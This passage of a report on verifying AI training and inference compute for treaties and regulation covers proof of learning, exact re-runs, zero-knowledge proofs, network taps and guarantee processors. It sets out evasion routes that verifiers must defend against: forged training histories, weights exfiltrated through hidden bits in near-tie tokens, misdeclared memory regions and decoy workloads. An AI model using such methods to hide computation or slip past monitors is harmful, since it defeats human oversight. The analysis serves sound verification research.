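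The operator has to keep a transcript for every run on the monitored chips, including small experiments, because an unexplained shard could come from a run of any size. Shavit would treat a refusal to explain a shard as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

### Proof of Learning

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit adapts a less compute-intensive method from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed the method for disputes over who owns a model. Someone who steals a finished model has its final weights but not the intermediate ones, so the true owner can prove its claim by producing a training history that holds up when a verifier re-runs parts of it.

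The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks a saved copy of the weights Wᵢ, repeats the next k training steps with the recorded data, and gets W′ᵢ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the recorded weights and the recalculated ones (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), and ε is the tolerance.

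Suppose 10,000 chips perform a 10²⁶ FLOP training run of 100,000 steps in 116 days and save the weights every 100 steps. The transcript then has 1,000 segments. Re-running 30 of them would take 3% of the original computation, or about 35 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. The chance that at least one of the 30 was false would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, if the operator had faked a tenth of the segments, but only 3% if it had faked a single one.

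An operator may need to falsify only one segment of a record. It could present a model it had already trained as the random starting point of a much smaller run. Jia and colleagues test for this by comparing the distribution of the starting weights with that of a random number generator. In their experiments, weights failed this test at the 1% level after fewer than ten training steps. They also re-run the segments with the largest weight changes first, because honest training usually changes the weights in small steps and a false segment may contain an unusually large one.

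#### Why the check needs a tolerance

The same training steps can give slightly different weights each time because chips round their results, and the rounding error depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on which thread finishes first.

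Jia and colleagues found that the error from repeating a single step was close to zero, while the randomness in the result, measured as entropy, grew in proportion to the number of steps. A verifier can therefore set a tighter tolerance if the operator saves the model's weights more often. Each copy of a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, so over a run of 100,000 steps, saving every 100 steps would take 200 terabytes and saving every step would take 20 petabytes.

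A check that tolerates honest errors also lets small dishonest ones through. Shavit reports that later papers demonstrated attacks that got false histories past the original check. These attacks generally exploited the tolerance and the segments the verifier was unlikely to re-run, so that making a false history took less work than real training. Shavit described the methods available in 2023 as heuristic, meaning that they lacked a proof of security against new attacks.

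### Can different data produce the same weights?

A training history that passes every re-run might still not be the true one, if other data would have led to the same weights. The gradient for a layer, XᵀG, is a sum with one term for each training example. Different sets of examples can give the same sum, just as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 do.

In 2022, Thudi and colleagues replaced the batches in a training history with others that produced nearly the same updates, and concluded that weights alone can't show which data a developer used. Baluta and colleagues replied in 2023 with conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same update. These held at every point in training they sampled, including points that the earlier method would have classed as replaceable. Suliman and colleagues later found that the substitute batches left errors much larger than those from ordinary rounding,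 so a verifier with a tight tolerance would detect them.

A rough count also suggests that two unrelated batches would almost never produce exactly the same update to a large model by chance. A batch of a million tokens from a vocabulary of about 130,000 holds at most about 17 million bits of information, while an update to 100 billion 16-bit weights has 1.6 trillion bits to match. The count does not rule out a substitute batch that an operator constructs on purpose.

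The disagreement is largely over how close a match has to be. Approximate substitutes exist, but exact ones appear to be very hard to find, so the scheme's security depends heavily on how small the verifier can make ε, the allowed mismatch. The experiments used models far smaller than those the legal thresholds cover.

### Proof of training transcript

An operator hiding a violation has an advantage over a thief, because it already has the true history and only needs to change the incriminating parts. It may also be willing to spend more on a false transcript than it spent on the original training. Shavit calls the stronger protection needed against such an operator "proof of training transcript".

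In Shavit's definition, the verifier must accept a true transcript with high probability. A transcript counts as false if its data differ from the original by more than a set number of insertions and deletions, or if its settings differ by more than a set distance. A protocol is J-efficient if the check takes at most J computing time, and F-hard if making a false transcript that passes reliably takes at least F. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, a verifier might hope for a J of 10²⁴ FLOP and an F of at least 10²⁷. Shavit left finding a protocol with proven values of J and F as an open problem, but he suggested several defenses.

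The operator must generate the starting weights of every run with a known random number generator and a short seed. This prevents it from reporting one long run as a series of short ones. A 64-bit seed allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ starting points, a tiny fraction of the possible sets of weights, so the operator could not realistically find a seed that generates an already trained model. The verifier can check the seed exactly, so this is stronger than testing whether the weights look random.

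When the run starts, the firmware logs a hash of the settings and the ordered training data. The operator doesn't yet know when the snapshots will occur or what weights they will capture, so it can't design a false transcript that leads to those weights.

The operator must commit to its transcript without knowing every test that the verifier will run. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Keeping tests secret could conflict with using the trusted cluster, since an operator will want to inspect any program that handles its data. The verifier could wait to reveal a test until the operator has committed, but the operator would then know about that test in later inspections.

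Reinforcement learning makes it harder to commit to the data, because the model writes much of it during training. Shavit saw no obvious solution. An operator could instead commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds, which together with the weights should determine each attempt. The verifier would then have to re-run the inference as well as the weight updates, and small differences in inference could change the text the model writes, and therefore the later training.

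The snapshot also covers only one shard, so an operator might try to invent the rest of the model around it. Shavit argues that this is probably no easier than faking a whole history, because the invented layers would need a believable training history of their own and would have to exchange exactly the right values with the shard.

### Making re-runs exact

If training gave identical weights every time, the verifier could set ε to zero and compare hashes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses a difficult case, in which the operator and the auditor have different types of GPU. Its method trains at a higher precision than the final model needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records the rounding decisions that could differ between GPUs. The auditor applies those decisions when it repeats the training. The method reproduced training exactly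 across three types of NVIDIA GPU, on models of up to 117 million weights.

If both parties use the same hardware, fixing the order of operations may be enough for a re-run to reproduce the original result. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that this slowed training by between 1.6% and 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s, with most of the slowdown in the backward pass. The method is harder to extend to the largest models, where chips within a server have to combine parts of each layer's result. The existing reproducible settings for that step lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between chips.

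### Refereed re-computation

Exact repetition also lets two parties that have each run the same job settle a dispute with little extra work. They compare hashes of the weights halfway through. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and if they differ, it is in the first. Repeating this on the half that contains the disagreement finds the first step on which they differ in about 17 rounds for a run of 100,000 steps.

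*Verde* (2025) continues the search within that step until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. A referee then performs that operation to see who was right. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The parties that trained the model have to store and hash intermediate checkpoints and repeat short segments.

The method suits a customer who pays two companies to train the same model and can assume that at least one is honest. It suits a regulator less well, because nobody is likely to repeat a 10²⁶ FLOP run just for comparison. But the method could settle disputes about a segment that the verifier has re-run. If the operator claimed that a failed check came from a fault in the trusted cluster, the search would narrow the dispute to one operation that both sides could examine.

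### Re-running inference from network traffic

In principle, checking inference is easier than checking training, because each answer depends only on a fixed model, a prompt and a random seed. The verifier needs a reliable record of the prompts and answers, which can come from a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes taps as part of a system with six largely independent layers. Other layers include security features inside chips and measures involving people, such as whistleblower programs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The verifier can later choose some of the hashes, and the operator must bring the matching data to a secure facility, where a machine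 re-runs the work.

The kind of trusted cluster Shavit proposed requires chips that both sides trust, and rival states may never agree on any. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026), a draft by Naci Cankaya published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to avoid that requirement. Ordinary AI chips re-run the work, while each side relies on its own very simple devices for hashing and comparing. Cankaya favors offline facilities for the re-runs and would turn to cryptographic proofs if they mature.

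#### Tolerance for randomness in inference

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Chatbot software usually adds randomness before choosing one, so answers vary. If the verifier knows the seed used to generate that randomness, its re-run should choose the same token, except when rounding reverses the order of two nearly equal scores. If rounding shifts each score by at most 0.01, the re-run can differ only where the two best scores were within 0.02 of each other. If the operator had secretly used a smaller model, the scores would differ by much more and mismatches would be common.

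These near-ties give the operator some freedom to hide data in its answers. If the verifier would accept either of two tokens at one position in every hundred, the operator could encode one hidden bit per hundred tokens by choosing between them. In a service that writes 4.3 trillion tokens a day, that is about 5.4 gigabytes a day, enough to send out a 200-gigabyte model in 37 days. Software that makes inference exactly reproducible would remove most of this freedom, but it would have to fix the order of additions and record which requests the chip processed together.

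A verifier can put an upper limit on the share of false answers by checking a sample. If 300 randomly chosen answers all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers would fail. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the service, but the result covers only traffic that the taps recorded.

#### Pilots

Engineers have only begun to test these systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, a published method for checking a model's output despite rounding differences. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the pilot's aims but reports no overhead or detection rate. It also mentions that Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification tools on H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the tools and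 publishes the failures.

Taps for training would have to handle far more data. At four bytes per token, 4.3 trillion tokens take up about 17 terabytes. One copy of a model with 100 billion weights could send that much in 86 training steps. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unsolved problems with tapping the fast links between chips, including whether the optical signal needs amplifying after the tap splits it and how to sample many parallel fibers. He suggests starting with a demonstration on inference only.

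A tap that only has to measure the volume of traffic could be simpler. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on the bandwidth between chips affected training differently from inference. With this approach, the verifier needs to know only the amount and rate of communication, not its contents. Training methods that communicate rarely would weaken it, for the same reason that they weaken traffic counters as evidence.

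### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator convince a verifier that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing its private data, and neither side needs a trusted cluster. The operator first publishes a commitment, such as a hash, that fixes its data and weights. It then produces a proof that a particular calculation on the committed data gave the stated result.

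*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides these proofs into three classes. Proofs of inference show that a committed model produced an output from a given input. Proofs of training show that the operator performed the forward pass, backward pass and weight update of each step on the committed data. Audit proofs show something narrower, such as that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. Some audit proofs take the same amount of work however long the training was, but they cannot show whether training crossed a compute threshold, because a short run and a long one could reach the same score.

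*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, involves randomness, and builds each step on the last. Researchers have therefore concentrated on LoRA and similar methods, which change few weights. The reported times below are for single steps or passes.

| System | What it proved | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
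| zkLLM | One forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on a model with 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens, changing only added weights | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Falafel | One training round of LeNet, a small image-recognition network | About 150 seconds |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the figures for zkLLM and VeriLoRA. Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues (2026) developed Falafel, whose proof for that round is 70 kilobytes. Earlier work produced proofs of training for image models with tens of millions of weights.

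*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows that producing proofs takes far longer than checking them. The operator needs 17 seconds to prove each step, so proving 10,000 steps takes almost two days. The verifier can check a combined proof for all 10,000 on a laptop in about 0.13 seconds.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long it would take to prove full training steps for 14 models, the largest with 13 billion weights. It measured the individual operations on an A100, using artificial data and one 512-token sequence at a time, and added up the results for each model. It did not prove a complete training run. Proving was up to 70 times slower when other users were active on the same machine, so the totals probably understate the time needed in ordinary conditions.

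Systems that generate proofs of training cannot yet handle runs as large as those that laws cover. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000. A 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 1.16 million chip-days, so at that rate its proof would occupy 10 million chips for almost 160 years.

Another obstacle is that these proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so the operator first has to convert the model's floating-point numbers to a fixed-point format. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. The final weights would also differ slightly, so their hash would not match that of a snapshot the firmware had signed.

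#### Proving a sample of the operations

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that avoids both problems by proving a random sample of the original floating-point operations:

- Before training, the operator publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the model.
- During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers, so that the operator can't invent a consistent set of results for a run that never happened.
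- When the verifier challenges a step, the operator re-runs it and proves that randomly chosen values match both the published hashes and the rules of arithmetic.

The proof can be small because checking one number takes little work. Checking one entry of a layer's output Y = XW means multiplying one row of X by one column of W. If X is b × m and W is m × n, this takes m multiplications, while computing the whole product takes bmn. Checking a few hundred random entries would expose a mostly invented result but would probably miss a few wrong numbers.

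They estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model, mostly to make the calculations reproducible. The estimate combines small-scale measurements with projections, and nobody has built the system. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, traffic within a server, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

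### Why a proof of one job doesn't exclude another

Even if an operator proves beyond doubt that it trained a permitted model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the proof doesn't show what its chips did the rest of the time. Enforcing a rule against large runs also requires evidence that no prohibited run took place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* explicitly leaves undeclared computing resources outside its scope.

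Shavit's scheme gets closer to that evidence because the operator has to explain every snapshot that an inspector selects. A large enough sample would probably include one from a hidden run. The check covers only monitored chips, and it works only if the firmware correctly identifies the weights in memory. Otherwise, a chip that holds two models could log the permitted one every time.

Operation counters could cover some of this gap. Suppose chip 0417 recorded 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour and re-running its declared work takes 1.3 × 10¹⁸. The difference is 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 7% of the recorded total. Ten thousand chips with the same difference in every hour of a year would have 8.8 × 10²⁴ unexplained FLOP, almost the EU's threshold. An honest operator would also have some unexplained operations, from failed jobs or recalculated intermediate results, so the verifier would need to know how many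 were normal.

Another approach is to leave the operator little room for hidden work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists several strict measures against the secret use of inference chips for reinforcement learning:

- requiring proofs of work or of memory use that account for more than 95% of the computing;
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that the operator can't finish loading new versions of a model;
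- re-running outputs closely enough to keep the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%.

A 5% remainder can still be large. On 10,000 chips, it equals the full output of 500, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 231 days. Training with that compute would be much harder if the operator also couldn't keep new weights in memory or move the results out.

Taps at the edge of a cluster rely on the same idea. They can't show that nothing else ran inside, but they can make it hard to send out the results of undeclared work through the tapped cables. The operator might still store and run a hidden model inside the cluster. The taps would then have to detect the model's answers leaving, or new instructions reaching it, among traffic the operator had declared as something else.

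## What if the inputs or declarations are misleading?

A re-run and a zero-knowledge proof both establish that program f on input x gave output y. The proof refers to a hash that only x matches, so the operator can't later substitute other data. But the proof doesn't show what x is or where it came from. It could be a month of customers' questions, or exercises that the operator wrote to produce training data for a new model. A compute total defined by law may depend on which it was.

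A verifier can check some properties of x from the data alone. If a rule limits a dataset to 10¹³ tokens, the operator can run a second program g that counts tokens, and prove the result for the same hash. The verifier can't check the data's origin this way. Suppose two companies hold identical files of math problems. One bought its copy from a textbook publisher, and the other had a prohibited model write the text. Any program gives the same result on both files, so no proof about the file alone can distinguish them. The verifier needs outside evidence, such as a signature the publisher added on release, and then has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

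Statements signed by the chip have the same limit. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes proposed certificates that would let a chip confirm that specific code and data produced a model. Such a certificate would identify the data but not describe what they contain.

### Misdescribed data

Suppose an operator declares two trillion tokens of output as answers to customers. Network taps recorded the prompts, and re-runs reproduce the answers. But the operator's own software wrote a tenth of the prompts, and the answers to those went into a training set. All the hashes match, and the declaration is false only in saying that all the output went to customers.

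To find this out, the verifier has to examine the prompts. Operators won't hand over private conversations, so an agreed program would read the text in a secure setting such as Shavit's trusted cluster. The program doesn't need to be very accurate. Suppose it flags 20% of the operator's exercises and 1% of real questions. A sample of 300 prompts from an honest service would produce about three flags. A sample of the same size from this operator would contain about 30 exercises and produce about nine flags. An honest service would produce that many less than 0.5% of the time.

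The calculation depends on the 1% being right for this particular service. A tutoring company's real customers send exercises all day, and no program could distinguish their questions from identical ones that the company wrote itself. Ruiloba Portilla lists frequency analysis, data tracing and inspection by trained AI models as ways to test declared data, and notes that none of them is conclusive alone.

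Payments are another source of evidence. If customers paid a dollar per million tokens, the invented prompts in this example would leave a gap of about $200,000 in the accounts. That check fails for a free service, and an operator could forge invoices or pay itself through another company.

### The wrong region of memory

Suppose chip 0417 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A permitted model with 2 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes, and a larger model that the operator is secretly training takes up most of the rest. The operator's software declares that the weights are in the 4-gigabyte region. The firmware correctly hashes that region and signs the hash every time. The operator can fully account for the permitted model's training, and the disguise takes up a twentieth of the chip's memory.

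The firmware can't find the weights on its own, so Shavit proposes that it log the declared memory region together with the compiled program. The verifier could later match the compiled program to the operator's source code and analyze how the program allocates memory. In this example, the analysis should find that an optimizer update writes to addresses outside the declared 4 gigabytes.

The verifier would need the source code, which many operators would refuse to reveal, so this analysis might also have to take place inside the trusted cluster. The verifier would also need a compiler that produces the same machine code each time and a program with a predictable memory layout. Many programs request memory as they run, and the addresses they get can depend on what else is on the chip. Shavit suggests changing the standard libraries that generate training code to make memory use easier to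 check.

Hashing the whole memory would remove the need for a declaration. At 1,000 snapshots a day across 10,000 chips, a 116-day run would leave about 9.3 petabytes of copies, which a company with that many chips could afford to store. But the copies would include temporary results that change constantly. To reproduce the hash, a re-run would have to stop at exactly the same point in the calculation, with everything in memory at the same addresses.

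### Decoy work

An operator can also mislead a verifier with a record that is true but incomplete. Suppose chip 0417 serves a chatbot with a permitted model and also trains another model. The operator declares the right region of memory for the chatbot, and re-runs confirm its answers. The record is evidence that the chip served a chatbot, but a careless reader might conclude that it did nothing else.

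Random snapshots help if the two jobs take turns in the same memory. If the hidden job occupies the chip 10% of the time, each snapshot has a 10% chance of capturing it. Three snapshots would catch it 27% of the time, and 60 snapshots (a month's worth from 20 chips on the same schedule) would catch it 99.8% of the time.

This works only if the operator can't tell when a snapshot is coming. Shavit considered having a central server choose the moments instead of having the firmware interrupt at random, which could reduce the number of snapshots. But the signal would pass through the operator's equipment, and the operator could delay it while swapping the weights. An H100 can exchange roughly 64 gigabytes per second with its server, so replacing 40 gigabytes of weights would take less than a second.

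The timing of a snapshot doesn't help when the declared and undeclared jobs are in memory at once, because the snapshot covers only the declared region. LoRA trains only added weights, so a chip could use it to fine-tune the permitted model while every snapshot of that model's weights matched the declared hash.

The verifier would then have to account for all of the chip's capacity, including memory and operations. If the declared job explains 50 of the 80 gigabytes, the operator could fill the other 30 with random data and prove on request that the data are still there, as in the timed memory test. The verifier could also check the chip's counter for operations that the declared job doesn't explain. A hidden job needs both memory and operations, so a tight limit on either one restricts it.

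These limits are hard to make tight enough to rule out LoRA. For a model with 30 billion weights, adding 1% more would take about 2.4 gigabytes of memory, including gradients and optimizer values. A chatbot's memory use can vary by more than that as conversations start and finish. Ruiloba Portilla makes a similar point about sensors outside the chip, which could be used to check total operations against the operator's declaration. He expects this check to work best for large violations, because chips vary so much in how busy they are.

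Most of these countermeasures exist only as proposals:

| Countermeasure | What the verifier needs | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the data | A secure setting that both sides trust, agreed test programs, and comparison figures from honest services | Proposed; Amodo's pilot checks a model's outputs, which would not reveal who wrote the prompts |
| Analyzing the program's memory layout | The logged machine code, the source code and a reproducible compiler | Proposed by Shavit in 2023 |
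| Random snapshots | Firmware that can interrupt the chip without warning | Proposed; Ansari rated the regular logging of weight hashes as still needing research and development |
| Accounting for all capacity | Signed counters, re-runs of declared work, and control of spare memory | Partly built; Monfared and colleagues tried the memory test on an H100, but a server's owner can alter today's counters |

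### Tachographs

Regulators have faced false inputs to signed records before. A digital tachograph records how long a truck or bus driver has been driving, so that inspectors can enforce limits on working hours. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) dates the first generation of these devices to May 2006. A motion sensor at the gearbox sends a signal to a unit in the cab, which records speed and distance and signs the data that inspectors download.

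*Security evaluation and certification of digital tachograph sensors*, from the Swedish defense procurement agency FMV, gives reducing fraud and improving enforcement as the main reasons for securing the digital tachograph system. The EU set security requirements for the sensor, the unit in the cab and the cards that drivers insert.

Even so, a signature can't protect the physical connection between the gearbox and the sensor. If a sensor sends 8,000 pulses per kilometer, a truck that travels 80 kilometers in an hour should produce 640,000 pulses. If someone has unscrewed the sensor from the gearbox, it sends none, and the unit in the cab signs a record that the truck stood still for that hour. The EU's security rules list unscrewing the sensor among the attacks that designers should expect, along with heat, electromagnetic interference and the replay of old signals.

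The EU's main change was to add other evidence about the same movement. The 2016 regulation sets technical requirements for smart tachographs, which include a satellite receiver and a radio link that sends data to roadside inspectors. The unit must also compare the sensor's signal with an independent source of information on the vehicle's motion. A diagram in *Smart Tachograph*, by the tachograph supplier Intellic, marks positions at the start and end of a journey and after every three hours of accumulated driving. In the example, the start and end positions would be 80 kilometers apart, although the sensor had recorded no movement.

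A cheat could also fake the satellite signal, but the two false signals would then have to agree. The EU also tightened the requirements for the motion sensor itself. JRC's *Digital Tachograph* (2017), from the European Commission's research center, sets out the sensor's security requirements. Manufacturers can have the sensor tested separately from the rest of the system.

Old equipment remains a weakness. The 2016 regulation allows first-generation devices to stay in domestic transport until the end of their lives, and older AI chips without logging features would similarly stay in data centers.

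### Cameras that sign photographs

Some cameras sign each photograph when they take it, so that editors can distinguish it from an AI-generated image. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The signed record, called a Content Credential, includes details such as the device, the time and any later edits, and a hash ties it to the image file.

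According to C2PA (2025), credentials show that the provenance data are well formed and unaltered and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, but not whether the data are "true". In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise caution that validated provenance doesn't prove that the content is true.

C2PA's security guidance describes two ways a camera could sign a misleading image. An attacker could insert false data between the lens and the processor, or photograph a picture on a high-definition television. In the second case the camera works as designed, but the viewer draws the wrong conclusion about the scene.

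Nikon had a failure closer to the first kind. It added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera with a firmware update on 27 August 2025. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how the photographer Adam Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure function to get around the authenticity check. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he first obtained a valid credential for a picture taken with a camera that lacked the signing feature, and later for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane. The genuine camera signed the false image, so he didn't need to steal a key or break the signature scheme.

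In an email that PetaPixel quotes, Nikon wrote that it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, and that it would invalidate the certificates it had loaded onto cameras. These steps didn't stop the problem at once, because a camera that stayed offline could go on signing. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, warns that such a camera will continue to display a revoked certificate as valid. The checking software could look up whether a certificate had been revoked but didn't do so by default, so Horshack's images still passed until he turned the check on. In May 2026, DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* still described Nikon as working on such functions.

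Manufacturers and standards bodies have strengthened the link between scene and signature in several ways:

- Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records information at capture that helps show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. Sony adds that the service doesn't verify whether what a photo is claimed to show is true.
- Canon warns that the signed capture time comes from the camera's own clock, which may be wrong, and adds timestamps from outside authorities. A timestamp shows that the photograph existed by a certain moment, though not how long before.
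- C2PA now runs a program that assesses the security of products that create credentials. The signing certificate records the product's security level, so a viewer can give more weight to a better-protected device.
- Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results, and recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a device's hardware.

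### Applying these lessons to chips

The changes to tachographs and cameras suggest ways to improve a chip's record. The most useful is to add an independent measurement. A power meter outside the chip could check an operation counter, as the satellite receiver checks the motion sensor, and the operator would have to falsify both consistently. However, power is a weaker check than position, because many more workloads fit a given power reading than journeys fit a given position.

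A usage record could also show where each value came from. In the entry for chip 0417, the operation count would be labeled "measured by firmware", while the memory region and type of work would be labeled "declared by operator". The signature covers both kinds of field, so without labels a verifier could easily give the operator's claims the same weight as the chip's measurements.

Nikon's experience suggests that verifiers should plan for having to withdraw trust. If engineers found a flaw in a chip's logging, the maker would have to revoke the affected certificates, and every verifier's software would have to check for revocation by default. Verifiers would also have to decide what to do with months of records the flaw might have affected.

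None of this helps much in determining what the data means. A second sensor can check a first sensor's report that a truck moved or that a camera's subject has depth, but there is no comparable check for a prompt. A customer's question and an invented exercise both reach the chip as sequences of integers, and the chip processes them in the same way. They differ in who wrote the text and why, which no instrument at the chip can measure.

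Signing data at its source would provide evidence from closer to the author. C2PA's credentials can list the earlier files behind an image, including the prompt given to an AI system, and each of those files can carry its own credential. Developers could keep a similar history for training text, with a signature at every stage from the author to the finished dataset. Most existing text is unsigned, so a missing signature would prove little. Young and colleagues point out that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer, so the history would be only as reliable as its first entry. In the chatbot example, the operator could create the customer accounts itself and sign invented questions as if customers had written them.

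## Can the operator be made to declare work before it runs?

The checks described so far let the operator run any program and leave the verifier to work out afterward what it was. A chip could instead accept only work in a form the verifier can check. The operator would describe each job to a small trusted component, which would compare the description with the agreed rules and with what the chip did. The chip would not run a program too obscure to classify, so the operator, rather than the verifier, would have to deal with it.

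*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part report commissioned by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the most detailed design of this kind. The design, described in the second part, adds a small separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator, checks its work against the rules and signs a certificate with the result. In the strongest version, an "interlock" sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, and the guarantee processor can read or block whatever passes. A sealed enclosure protects these parts from tampering.

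Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to check a job, which differ mainly in how much the operator has to declare.

### Logging with a later audit

The chip runs any work it is given, and the operator explains it later. As in Shavit's scheme, the operator must account for random snapshots of the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne say the log could also list the kernels the chip ran and its pattern of network traffic.

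An operator would find it hard to deny running a kernel that the log contains, but it could write code whose purpose isn't obvious. Skilled engineers would have to read that code, and every developer builds its models differently. Logging would therefore take up auditors' time and threaten the operator's secrecy more than it would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs on site until an incident, like an airplane's flight recorder, or releasing them after a delay, when the secrets in them are worth less. With a six-month delay, the verifier would learn about a 116-day run only after it had finished.

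### Automatic scanning of unmodified work

Here the guarantee processor classifies each job itself, using clock cycles, power, memory use, the number of chips and the communication between them. The developer doesn't change its software, and only the result leaves the machine. Rahman and Tajdari tested the same approach without a trusted component, and an operator can try the same disguises here.

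Petrie and Aarne propose several ways to make disguise riskier. The operator could be required to hand over its kernels, since a false account is harder to keep consistent across several kinds of evidence. A language model running on the same site could read the kernel logs and look for camouflage. The verifier could also rescan old logs whenever it improved the classifier, so a disguise that worked at first might be caught later. That would deter an operator who fears exposure, but not one who plans to break the rules openly and can keep adjusting its program until it passes.

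Honest developers may have to reveal their work to clear themselves of a false alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer could instead build a small, unrelated, permitted program that sets off the same alarm. Someone would have to write that program for each kind of false alarm, and the verifier would still have to decide whether the resemblance was close enough.

### Declaring the computation graph

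A computation graph lists the operations in a job and the data that pass between them. For one layer of a model, a training step might appear as:

1. Multiply X by W to get Y.
2. Receive G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y.
3. Multiply Xᵀ by G to get the gradient of W.
4. Replace W with W − ηXᵀG.

The last line shows that the job changes the weights, which a hash of the same program would not reveal. The operator would build its declaration from a menu of standard operations. Petrie and Aarne expect this menu to be fairly short because accelerators are specialized. Google's own AI chips, for example, mainly support matrix operations, ordinary arithmetic and a few other functions.

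With a static declaration, the operator submits the whole graph in advance. The guarantee processor checks it against the rules and then confirms that the chip carries it out. This suits a fixed number of inference steps with an ordinary network, but not a mixture-of-experts model, because the choice of weights for each token depends on the data.

With a dynamic declaration, the operator declares each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor then examines a list of what happened instead of everything a program might do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. But the system checks the whole job while it is running, so a prohibited run could begin before the system stopped it.

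The guarantee processor also has to confirm that the chip performed the declared operation. Petrie and Aarne propose that it recalculate a random part of each result. They want it to be as fast as one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's speed. The product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices has about 16.8 million entries, and a processor that fast could check about 87,000 of them in the time the chip takes to compute them all. If the operator had made up one entry in 10,000, the chance of missing every false one would be about 0.02%. The timing is harder than the arithmetic, because the chip may overwrite the inputs before the guarantee processor has read them.

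A correct graph still wouldn't show who wrote the input text. A checker would also have to recognize training no matter how the operator arranged the operations. Petrie and Aarne list detecting gradient descent and reinforcement learning among the harder checks, which would come after simpler ones such as counting operations.

They estimate that a chip might run ten kernels a second, each taking one kilobyte to describe. At 10 kilobytes per second, one chip would produce about 100 gigabytes of declarations in 116 days, which is easy to store. But 100,000 chips working together would produce a gigabyte per second, and a million would produce ten gigabytes per second, which is faster than a single solid-state drive can write. No single chip could store the whole graph, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the checking or pass along summaries.

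### Approved software frameworks

Most developers write AI programs with a framework such as PyTorch, which is a library of ready-made functions. A verifier could approve one framework and make it the only way to use the chip.

The framework could leave out functions that a prohibited job would need, or build checks into the ones it offers. For example, the developer might have to enter the number and size of a model's layers, and the framework would create the model from those figures, so the declared size would be the real size. Nobody could write a prohibited job, so there would be no false alarms about one.

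Leaving the training function out of a framework would not be enough to prevent training, because a program could still assemble a backward pass from ordinary matrix multiplications. The framework would also have to stop programs from loading their results back in as weights. Even then, an operator could misstate who had asked for the output or what it was for.

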